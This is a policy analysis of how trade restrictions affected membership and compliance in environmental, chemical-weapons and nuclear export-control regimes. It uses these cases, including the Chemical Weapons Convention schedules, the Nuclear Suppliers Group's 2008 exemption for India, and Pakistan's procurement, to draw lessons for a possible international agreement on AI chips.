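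In a laboratory experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg then tested two ways of starting a club. In some groups, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to contributions for everyone. In others, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Players linked the two issues more often when one vote was enough, but they were then less likely to cooperate successfully. Overall, the groups that required a minimum number of votes did better, which supports Barrett's case for a participation clause.

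*Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) reports a harsher test, in which members had to give something up to punish outsiders, and outsiders could retaliate. The experiment divided 315 students in Bologna into groups of three, and each group played one of five versions of a game for 30 rounds. In every round, each player could keep 12 points or contribute them to the group. If all three contributed, each finished with 18 points, but any one player would have earned more by keeping the 12. In the club version, players who joined had to punish those who did not contribute. The target of each punishment lost 8 points if it was the smallest player but only 2 if it was the largest, to reflect that trade sanctions hurt large economies less.

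The club raised contributions compared with a game without clubs or punishment, but it did not raise total earnings, probably because punishment and retaliation used up the gains. Barrett's model avoids this loss because everyone joins, but the students did not reliably all join, even in groups of three.

Barrett points out that trade penalties affect only the part of an economy that trades, so a country may accept them rather than cut emissions across its whole economy under a climate treaty. He prefers separate treaties for industries that compete internationally, such as aluminum, where twelve countries account for 82 percent of production. The AI chip industry is even more concentrated. But a state could value its use of AI at home, such as in its armed forces, far more than anything it buys or sells abroad.

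### Evidence from the ozone treaty

Statistical studies disagree about whether trade restrictions brought countries into the Montreal Protocol. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner (2015), who found that, because of the trade restrictions, early members led other countries to join, as the tipping model predicts. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) dispute that the restrictions made joining more attractive.

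Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, studied regional trade agreements, in which groups of countries lower trade barriers among themselves. They found 44 that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol. A country that wants to trade freely with its partners has a reason to ratify the Protocol's amendments, because the ban on trade with non-parties could otherwise restrict that trade. Lundberg and colleagues therefore tested whether trade agreements and ozone clauses sped up ratification of four amendments from the 1990s. They could not test the original treaty, because most countries had joined it before such clauses became common.

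Lundberg and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. The first adjusts for differences between countries in income, region and status under the Protocol. It found that each trade agreement a country belonged to was associated with a 5 to 36 percent higher chance of ratification in a given year, depending on the amendment. The ozone clauses had no statistically significant effect beyond that. The second method, which they prefer, also adjusts for all differences between countries that stay constant over time. With this method, each trade agreement was associated with a 33 to 61 percent higher chance of ratification, and each ozone clause with a further increase of 22 to 180 percent, all statistically significant.

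The larger figures warrant caution because it is hard to separate the effect of trade agreements from the passage of time. A country's record in the data ends when it ratifies an amendment, and its number of trade agreements rarely falls, so it nearly always ratifies in the year when it has the most agreements so far. If the ozone clauses had a strong influence, the first method would probably also show some sign of it.

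The link between trade agreements and ratification fits Barrett's model, since a country that trades more has more to lose from a ban. It also fits the simpler explanation that governments that like international agreements sign many kinds of them. The threat of a ban also did not make countries ratify quickly. Developing countries took almost eight years on average to ratify the 1990 amendment, and the last country ratified it in 2012.

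After signing a trade agreement without an ozone clause, countries used more CFCs and halons relative to their limits, although on average they stayed below them. Agreements with a clause prevented this increase, and whether other members could enforce the clause through a formal dispute made no clear difference. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that most countries were already meeting their targets, so there was little to enforce. An AI agreement could not count on most parties already complying, since a limit on frontier training would matter most to the developers closest to that limit.

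### Evidence from 647 environmental agreements

Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025), in *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*, looked beyond the ozone treaty to 647 environmental agreements. They used a list of 48 types of trade provision, 28 that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it. They compared the agreements by how many states joined after each took effect and how often its members amended it, allowing for its age and the length of its text.

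According to the working paper of the same title, each additional type of trade restriction in an agreement was associated with about 15 percent more new members and 23 percent more amendments. Provisions that encourage trade had no clear relationship with either. One explanation for the new members is that companies shut out of a market press their governments to join. The treaty on Atlantic tuna, for example, restricts imports of fish caught by ships registered in non-member countries. Shipowners who lost access to those markets pressed the governments where their ships were registered, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fishing practices and joined.

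The amendments may have a different cause, since trade restrictions can strengthen companies inside the treaty that profit from stricter rules. This happened when chemical companies that had opposed the Montreal Protocol began to sell substitutes for CFCs. Support from such companies would matter for an AI agreement because its limits would need frequent revision. Companies that sell equipment for checking compliance would have a reason to support stricter limits, but it is less clear that the leading AI developers would.

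Very few of the restrictions in these data resemble the Montreal Protocol's ban. Only 23 agreements regulate imports from non-parties and 32 regulate exports to them, while 618 restrict the extraction of a natural resource. The study is therefore better evidence about restrictive treaties in general than about non-party trade bans.

It also cannot show that the restrictions caused the growth. Negotiators may include restrictions when they already expect many states to join, or leave them out when they expect outsiders to resist. A treaty on a global pollutant also has more potential members than one on a shared river, and more reason to regulate trade. Morin and colleagues adjusted for subject, funding and whether the United States or the European Union was an original member, and the relationship remained. When they adjusted for the number of original members, the estimated link between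 trade restrictions and new members fell by more than half and became only weakly significant. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the remaining link is due to the restrictions.

Settling the question would require comparing similar treaties that differ only in their trade rules, and few exist. The sample is also a poor guide to how states act when they fear for their security, because only five of the 647 agreements deal with weapons or security.

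## The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on selling to non-parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-parties in a field where governments fear for their security. Its parties may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and checks that parties destroy their weapons. By August 2025 the treaty had 193 parties.

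Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so the treaty controls trade in them instead of banning them outright. The rules are stricter for trade with non-parties than for trade between members.

### Three lists of chemicals

The treaty sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The following examples and rules come from *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by two OPCW officials, Rautenbach and Kumar.

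| Schedule | Civilian use | Examples | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | little or none | sarin, mustard gas, ricin | banned |
| 2 | some, but not in large commercial quantities | thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), dimethyl methylphosphonate (flame retardant) | banned since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | often in large commercial quantities | phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | allowed with an end-use certificate |

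Even parties can trade Schedule 1 chemicals with each other only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. No party may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

Parties may neither sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties nor buy them from non-parties. This ban followed a three-year transition period, during which non-parties could still buy the chemicals with an end-use certificate. The parties later exempted consumer goods in retail packaging and mixtures that contain little of a Schedule 2 chemical. The Montreal Protocol's parties, by contrast, extended their ban to finished products such as refrigerators.

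The strictest rules therefore cover the chemicals that non-parties need least. No economy depends on importing sarin, and Schedule 2 chemicals are by definition not large commercial products. Non-parties can still buy the Schedule 3 chemicals, which matter most to ordinary industry. This makes sense if the aim is to keep weapons materials from non-parties, but it gives a state with no interest in chemical weapons only a modest commercial reason to join.

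### A Schedule 3 sale

An American company that wants to sell triethanolamine to a cosmetics maker in Israel, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it, must first obtain an end-use certificate from the Israeli government. *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets this requirement and names the office in Israel's trade ministry that issues the certificate.

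The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* prescribes what an end-user certificate must contain. The certificate must state that the buyer will use the chemical only for purposes the treaty allows and will not transfer it to anyone else. It must also give the type and quantity of the chemical, its intended use, and the user's name and address. On the British form, *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals*, the user signs one part and an official of the recipient government signs and stamps another. If the user will turn the chemical into another product, the form also requires a description of that product and its use.

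The American company can then ship the triethanolamine, but it must send a copy of the certificate to BIS, the US export control office, within seven days. One certificate can cover several shipments, up to the total quantity stated on it. Without a certificate, the company would need an export license, which BIS generally refuses, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*.

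The certificate is a weak condition of supply. OPCW inspectors have no right to visit the cosmetics factory, because Israel has not accepted the treaty's inspections. If the Israeli government signed a false certificate, the seller might never find out. But the certificate is only the minimum. The treaty requires the exporting government to take "the necessary measures" to ensure peaceful use, so a cautious government could ask for more, such as a visit to the factory.

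The treaty required the parties to consider, five years after it took effect, whether sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties needed other measures. That date came in April 2002, and the parties have never adopted any such measures. One likely reason is that a ban would have cost exporters far more than the Schedule 2 ban did, because Schedule 3 chemicals are traded in much larger quantities. The possible benefit was also shrinking, because a stricter rule would have affected a small and declining number of buyers. By then 145 states had ratified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002).

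### The American chemical industry and the vote of 1997

The trade rules' influence is best documented in the United States, which had helped write them. The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, and Hungary became that country in October 1996. American senators therefore knew the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not they approved it. If they rejected it, the United States would be a non-party, and American companies would face restrictions meant for states suspected of making chemical weapons.

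The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the larger companies, estimated that staying out of the convention would cost $500 million to $600 million a year in two-way trade (imports and exports combined), according to the White House's *Industry, business support CWC*. In a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists, another supporter warned, less carefully, of up to $600 million in lost export sales alone. Even that would have been only about 1 percent of the industry's roughly $60 billion in annual exports. Little of the loss would have come immediately, since the Schedule 2 ban was three years away and the American government could have issued certificates in the meantime.

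Joining required little of most companies, however. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 companies, more than 90 percent of which would do little more than fill out a two-page form each year. Only about 140 were likely to receive routine inspections. Smaller businesses still complained of the burden at a Senate hearing that month.

Opponents of the treaty also thought trade explained the industry's position. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* acknowledged that the association's members would face stricter export limits if the United States did not ratify, but suggested that they might also hope to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. The association replied that the treaty would not override American export controls and would raise other countries' controls to the American standard, according to the Federation of American Scientists'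 *Industry strongly supports CWC*.

Other objections had nothing to do with trade. In the 23 April debate, one opponent's first complaint was that the treaty was "not global" (Congressional Record, 1997). Some states' absence can therefore become an argument for others to stay out, which is one reason a single holdout can do more damage than its size suggests.

The Senate approved the treaty the next day by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Approval required a two-thirds majority, so eight more opponents would have defeated it. The industry's support may well have made the difference, because senators who disliked regulation heard the companies that would be regulated ask for it. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining meant giving up very little that it wanted to keep. The threat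 of losing 1 percent of exports would hardly persuade a government to give up a weapon that it considered essential.

### Who joined around 2000

Rautenbach and Kumar write that the trade measures have effectively promoted universal membership. The dates when states joined support this only slightly. Eight states joined in 1999, twelve in 2000, when the Schedule 2 ban began, and four in 2001. The peak in 2000 is consistent with the deadline having mattered, but the numbers are small, and the twelve included Eritrea and Kiribati, which had hardly any chemical trade to protect.

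Nearly fifty more states joined after April 2002, when the ban had been in force for two years. If losing access to Schedule 2 chemicals had hurt them much, they would probably have joined sooner. The OPCW adopted a plan in October 2003 to recruit the remaining states through visits, invitations and help with legislation. Many small countries had probably not joined because they were short of officials and parliamentary time, rather than because they objected to the treaty.

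### Taiwan, again outside

China's claim to Taiwan keeps the island out of this treaty too. The American rules do not list Taiwan as a party, but they name three Taiwanese agencies that may issue end-use certificates. One of them runs the science park in Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry. Taiwanese companies can therefore buy Schedule 3 chemicals from the United States, but not Schedule 2 chemicals.

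The larger danger for Taiwan's chemical industry was that the parties would later extend the ban to Schedule 3, which covers the chemicals most widely used in industry. The industry could do little to prevent this. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause for exempting non-parties that follow its rules. Its Schedule 2 ban depends entirely on membership, so it would still apply to Taiwan even if Taiwan destroyed every suspicious chemical on the island and invited inspectors in.

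The United States has softened the effect where the treaty allows. It requires a license to export technology for some controlled chemicals to non-parties, but exempts Israel and Taiwan. An AI agreement would need to address Taiwan more deliberately, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A treaty that copied the Schedule 2 rule would forbid its parties from buying chips from their main supplier.

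### The four states still outside

According to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), four states had not joined the convention in August 2025: Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel, which signed in 1993, and South Sudan send observers to the annual conference, and South Sudan also takes part in other OPCW events. Egypt stays in contact through its embassy. North Korea did not formally respond to the OPCW's approaches or invitations.

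Trade pressure is weak against each non-party for different reasons. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has almost no chemical industry, so it loses little under the rules. North Korea is already under much broader sanctions, so a ban on a few more chemicals adds almost nothing. Egypt has long cited Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel cites the threats around it, so both treat joining as a question of the region's military balance. Each can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals with a certificate, which leaves the Schedule 2 ban as the main commercial penalty.

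In the 100-state example, such governments resemble a state that would lose more by joining than all its trade with members is worth. The parties could raise the penalty for staying out by banning Schedule 3 sales, but they would probably lose business without gaining a member. Egypt and Israel might respond to a regional settlement in which both made concessions, but chemical export rules cannot produce one.

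### Syria

Syria is a test of the denial effect because it built a large chemical arsenal while outside the treaty. American intelligence agencies told Congress in the 2000s that the program depended on foreign sources for important production equipment and for precursors, the chemicals used to make a weapon. In 2014 the British government acknowledged that British companies had exported chemicals to Syria in the 1980s that had probably gone into the program. The German government disclosed in 2013 that it had approved sales to Syria in the previous decade of chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but said it had found no sign that Syria had misused them.

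The British sales came before the treaty existed, so its rules could not have stopped them. They show that a later ban cannot take back what an outsider already has. The German sales were made while the treaty was in force and were legal. If Germany was right about how the goods were used, the sales did no harm, but a supplier that relies on a buyer's stated purpose has few ways to confirm it.

The export rules did not stop Syria from building a chemical weapons stockpile, although its dependence on imports should have made it especially vulnerable to them. When Syria declared the stockpile, it reported about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The rules may have made the program slower or more expensive, but that is hard to measure from outside.

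Trade restrictions did not bring Syria into the treaty either. In August 2013 a nerve-agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then negotiated a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the UN Security Council made the plan binding. Syria, which had stayed out through thirteen years of the Schedule 2 ban, joined in September, within a month of the threat of force.

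After Syria joined the convention, Bashar al-Assad's government hid part of its arsenal and went on using toxic gas. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. By August 2025 the OPCW's head had written 143 monthly reports on the country (OPCW, 2025). After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. In July 2026 the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's voting rights (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

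Joining the treaty also gave Assad's government a legal advantage. Parties can buy Schedule 2 chemicals, and they can buy Schedule 3 chemicals without an end-use certificate. Syria therefore escaped the restrictions on non-parties while it was still violating the ban on chemical weapons, although other sanctions continued to restrict its trade. An AI agreement that lifted chip controls as soon as a state ratified would have the same flaw. It would be safer to release the chips in stages, as inspectors confirmed that the state was complying.

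### Rules that some parties have not enacted

Because the treaty binds governments but companies sell the chemicals, each party has to pass laws that forbid and punish banned sales by its companies. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) found that by July 2025, 140 of the 193 parties had fully enacted the prohibitions on scheduled chemicals, including the rules on sales to non-parties. Another 11 had enacted them in part. The other 42, more than a fifth of the parties, had no such prohibition on record 28 years after the treaty took effect.

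The figures depend on governments' own reports, so the true position could be somewhat better or worse. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists 27 parties with no known legislation on the treaty, and only nine of them answered that year's request for information. The number of parties with all the basic laws has risen slowly, from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025.

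Most of the gaps are in countries with small chemical industries, while China, Germany, India and Japan all report full prohibitions. This makes the gaps less serious, but a country can resell chemicals it does not make. American rules under the treaty, for example, do not require a certificate when a buyer in another party resells American Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party, though other American controls may apply. Under the treaty rules, the reseller's government is responsible for checking the sale, and it may have no law to enforce.

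Parties declare their imports and exports to the OPCW each year, but even where laws exist, the amount the seller reports often differs from the amount the buyer reports. Rautenbach and Kumar attribute this to causes such as clerical errors, shipments that cross the new year and customs officers who do not know the rules. These discrepancies make it harder to notice a deliberately diverted shipment.

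Changes to the lists take even longer to reach national law. In 2019 the parties added several nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first change since the treaty began. The addition took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 parties had put the change into their law or confirmed that it applied automatically. Another 12 were still working on it, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. An agreement that defined restricted chips by their performance would have to update its definition much more often than once in 22 years.

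### The Australia Group and Article XI

Some governments did not want to depend on the treaty alone. During the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons, and it emerged that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several supplier countries introduced export controls, but their control lists differed, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. In 1985 Australia invited these countries to coordinate, which led to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that now includes 42 states and the European Union.

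The Australia Group is a supplier control. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, equipment and biological materials, and each member decides on export licenses under its own law. Members tell each other when they refuse a sale, and any member considering the same sale is expected to consult the one that refused before approving it. The lists include chemicals not on the treaty's schedules, and members apply the controls to buyers in any country that worries them, including parties to the treaty.

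This last practice caused a long dispute. Under Article XI of the treaty, parties should not keep restrictions among themselves that impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Iran, Cuba and other developing countries complained that they had accepted inspections and given up chemical weapons, yet the Australia Group, made up mostly of rich states, still treated them as suspects. They argued that the treaty's rules should determine who could buy chemicals and that the group should therefore disband. Similar complaints about export controls have since reached the UN General Assembly.

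Australia Group members reply that Article XI protects only peaceful trade and that every party has also promised never to help anyone acquire chemical weapons. They use licensing to keep that promise, and they say they refuse only a small share of applications. Their reading of the treaty is reasonable, since membership does not prove good faith, as Syria later showed. But the members had encouraged other states to expect fewer controls. In 1992, while negotiators were finishing the treaty, they committed to reviewing their controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied, but the controls are still in place.

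The United States could hardly have given up the Australia Group's export controls. The Heritage Foundation had mocked Article XI as a "Poison for Peace" program that would spread chemical weapons, and the Senate made the Group's survival a condition of approving the treaty. According to a text published by the Acronym Institute, President Clinton had to certify that nothing in the treaty obliged the United States to weaken the Group's controls. Under American rules, a sale to a party may still need a license on other grounds even when the treaty requires none.

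The drafters of an AI agreement would face the same conflict between inducement and denial. If chip-making states kept their own controls on members they distrusted, they could block sales to a state that had joined in bad faith, but an honest state would gain less by joining. India, long a critic of such export controls, joined the Australia Group in 2018.

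## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After India joined the Australia Group, the only main export-control group still closed to it was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates sales of nuclear goods. Its founders created it in response to India's explosion of a nuclear device in 1974.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All of these states except South Sudan have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed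 that it does.

### A treaty rule that reaches non-parties

Article III.2 of the NPT bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. Because the rule binds sellers, it also restricts supply to states that never joined the treaty. These include India, which has nuclear weapons but counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it first tested after the treaty's 1967 cutoff.

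The treaty does not list the equipment, so in 1971 the main suppliers began meeting as the Zangger Committee to agree on a list. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), the committee kept its status informal and its decisions non-binding. By August 1974 it had set out its rules in two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. But France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and would not accept rules tied to it.

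India's nuclear test in May 1974 exposed a different gap, as its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a study of British archives, notes that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. The United States responded by inviting Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to meet in London in 1975. The seven countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

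### How the group works

The group had 48 member governments in 2026. It has no treaty, secretariat or general budget, and its guidelines are not legally binding. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes two sets of guidelines. The first, from 1978, covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors and fuel. It also covers plants for enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both processes can yield bomb material. The second set, from 1992, covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses.

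A buyer's government must formally promise to use goods on the first list peacefully, to protect them from theft, and not to pass the most sensitive ones on without the seller's consent before it can receive them. Members must give the same assurances when they buy from each other, so joining the group does not make nuclear goods easier to buy, whereas joining the Chemical Weapons Convention does lift restrictions on a buyer.

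As in the Australia Group, each member decides on export licenses under its own law and consults any member that has refused a dual-use sale before approving the same sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls this the "no undercut policy". Since 2004, members have also agreed to control unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear weapons program.

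The group changes its guidelines only by consensus, so any member can block a change. The other members cannot stop a member from making a sale.

### Safeguards on one reactor or on a whole country

Suppose a country outside the NPT buys a reactor under safeguards that cover only the supplied item. IAEA inspectors count the fuel that goes in and comes out to check that none is missing. The country may still build a second reactor nearby, fuel it with its own uranium and make plutonium for bombs. Engineers trained at the first reactor can work at the second.

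Full-scope safeguards close this gap by covering all the nuclear material in the country. Non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT must already accept them, so making them a condition of supply adds no obligation for those states. A non-party would have to give up any weapons program, or at least hide it. To be supplied, it must therefore accept the treaty's main obligation without signing the treaty.

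Britain, Canada and the United States wanted this condition from the start. In September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers supported it and that two more would accept it if France did. France refused because it considered any link between exports and NPT membership discriminatory and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the communist bloc. Britain looked for a compromise in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, but American officials doubted it would work.

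The group published its guidelines in February 1978 without the condition. It had already stopped meeting by then and did not meet again until March 1991. Stewart attributes the break partly to France's position and partly to the Carter administration, which cared most about stopping reprocessing and took that question to another forum.

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 led the suppliers to meet again. France decided that year to join the NPT and did so in August 1992. Several members, including the United States and Germany, already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies. At a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992, the group made full-scope safeguards a condition for all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Members could still honor existing contracts, but were to bring them into line with the new rule as soon as possible. They could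 also make some exceptions for safety.

Iraq's hidden program helps explain when the group adopted the safeguards condition, but it explains less about what the condition required. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had already accepted full-scope safeguards, yet it had hidden the program from inspectors. The group responded to this case more directly with its new list of dual-use goods, because Iraq had bought unlisted items and used them to make listed ones. The safeguards condition mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel.

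France had held up the condition for about seventeen years. Once France was joining the treaty, the condition no longer threatened trade among the group's members, so it was much easier to adopt.

### What India lost and what it built

Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States stopped its own exports a few years later and urged other countries to do the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India had to finish a partly built Canadian-designed reactor alone, then adapted the design for a series of its own. Other suppliers filled some of the gaps. France took over fuel deliveries to an American-built power plant at Tarapur in the 1980s, and Russia agreed to build two large reactors at Kudankulam under a 1988 deal.

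India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. By 2008 it had 17 power reactors, most of them home-built, but they supplied less than 3 percent of its electricity. India's uranium deposits are poor, and many of its reactors were running far below capacity because they were short of fuel.

The shortage hurt electricity generation much more than the weapons program, because bombs need little uranium. A reactor run to make weapons material yields very roughly one kilogram of plutonium from each tonne of natural uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. A similar bomb would therefore take about six tonnes of uranium, which one of India's standard 220-megawatt power reactors burns in about two months. The suppliers had denied India a large civilian nuclear industry without stopping the weapons program that worried them.

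### The 2008 exemption

In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear trade with India. American law made that trade conditional on a decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. On 6 September 2008, the group's 45 members agreed to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. Members may now sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in civil facilities that the IAEA inspects.

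The decision refers to a series of Indian commitments and actions:

- separating civil nuclear facilities from military ones and placing the civil ones under IAEA safeguards
- signing an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access
- not spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology
- controlling its own nuclear exports and following the group's guidelines
- continuing its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests
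- working toward a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons

India chose which of its facilities counted as civil. Its plan put 14 of the 22 power reactors that it had or was building under safeguards and left out the other eight and its weapons facilities.

American officials argued that the deal would bring India into the nonproliferation mainstream. It would open some reactors to inspection for the first time and commit a capable nuclear producer to the suppliers' export rules. The group's statement also acknowledged India's energy needs, according to Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption*. Supporters could also point out that three decades of denying India nuclear trade had failed to stop its weapons program, so insisting on full-scope safeguards was unlikely to end it.

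Critics thought India was giving too little in return for nuclear trade. Robert Einhorn, a former American nonproliferation official, argued in 2005 that most of India's pledges restated its existing positions. India had already stopped testing and had for years supported negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution already required every state to control nuclear exports. Saira Bano, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that India became the first country allowed to trade with the group's members while keeping a nuclear weapons program.

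Less than three weeks before the suppliers' decision on India, Squassoni (2008), in *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, proposed four conditions for nuclear trade with the country. The suppliers should end trade if India conducted another nuclear test, deny it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and make trade depend on India keeping its other promises. They should also require India to declare that it had stopped making material for weapons, as the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had done. Squassoni called the first three conditions a bare minimum.

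The final text contained none of these as an explicit condition (Squassoni 2008, *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*). The text says the members based their policy on India's commitments, but it does not require them to stop selling if India breaks one. Members may call a meeting if circumstances require, and any further step would need consensus.

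Another objection was that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. This is true in principle, but the objection is weaker because bombs need little uranium. India could always have supplied its weapons program first and let its power plants run short. The imports spared it that choice and made it easier to expand both programs. Its arsenal grew from an estimated 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. Nobody can tell how much of this growth would have happened without the exemption. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

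The exemption also brought the United States less business than it brought its rivals. France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, within a month of the decision, and the French company Areva then supplied 300 tonnes of uranium. Russia signed an agreement in December. By June 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India, partly because a 2010 Indian law could make reactor suppliers pay for accidents. American law would also require the United States to cut off exports if India tested again, unless the president waived the requirement, while other countries' companies could keep selling.

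Some suppliers kept their own restrictions for much longer. Australian officials said in 2008 that they would not sell uranium to India because Australia's policy still required full-scope safeguards. Australia later changed the policy but did not agree to sell until July 2026 (Dutta, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, 2026). The following month, India announced plans to open its nuclear sector to private and foreign investors (The Express Tribune, *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*, 2026).

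India got most of what it wanted by holding out for 34 years while its market and its strategic value to the United States grew. An AI holdout with a large market might expect the same treatment from chip-making states, which would give it less reason to comply early.

### Stricter rules for enrichment

Under the original guidelines, suppliers only had to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In June 2011, after seven years of discussion, the group added specific criteria. Suppliers should not authorize such sales unless the buyer "is a Party to the Treaty" and fully complies with it (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies*, 2011). The buyer must also have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. Enrichment equipment must come as a "black box",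 which the buyer can operate but not copy.

Brazil and Argentina, both members of the group, had not signed Additional Protocols, and Brazil refused to accept new safeguards until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Horner reports in *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* that the members accommodated the two countries by adding an alternative to the rules, which accepted a regional inspection arrangement like the one they already shared for the time being. Critics saw this as a major flaw, because the regional system gives less assurance than an Additional Protocol.

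India had no vote and got no such alternative. Indian officials had often described the 2008 decision as a "clean waiver" of all the restrictions, but less than three years later the new rule shut India out of the most sensitive trade. An American official told Horner that the members had agreed on NPT membership as a criterion in 2004, before the India deal, and that the 2008 text explicitly left sensitive exports subject to the group's rules. That is a fair reading of the text. Even so, a state that accepts conditions of supply from an informal group has to expect that the group may change them and that its members will put their own interests first.

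### India's membership bid

Membership would give India a say in such changes. President Barack Obama announced his support for it in November 2010. The group's criteria for new members include belonging to and complying with the NPT or an equivalent regional treaty. In May 2011 the United States circulated a paper with two options for admitting India. The group could rewrite this criterion to fit India, or treat all the criteria as factors to consider, which a candidate need not meet in full.

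India formally applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and Pakistan applied the same month. China has led the opposition to India's membership, arguing that the group must first agree on criteria for all states outside the NPT. China may also want to protect Pakistan's application, which India could veto as a member. Between 2016 and 2018, India joined the Australia Group and two other export-control groups, on missiles and on conventional arms. China could not block India from these three groups because it belongs to none of them.

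India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India loses little trade from the delay, because the exemption already lets it buy reactors and fuel.

### Pakistan's purchases and its black market

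Pakistan began its weapons program after losing a war to India in 1971. It first tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which privately told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the sale. By then Pakistan had another route to bomb material, because the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had obtained designs for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, from the European company Urenco. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the enrichment program and bought parts from Urenco's suppliers.

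Pakistan mostly bought dual-use goods, which the guidelines did not yet cover, such as inverters, which control the electric current to a motor. Elevators use ordinary inverters, but certain high-frequency models can drive centrifuges. Stewart shows that British officials suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan was looking for such models. In October 1978 a trade department official reluctantly accepted controls, while still doubting that they would work and worrying that they would harm other exports.

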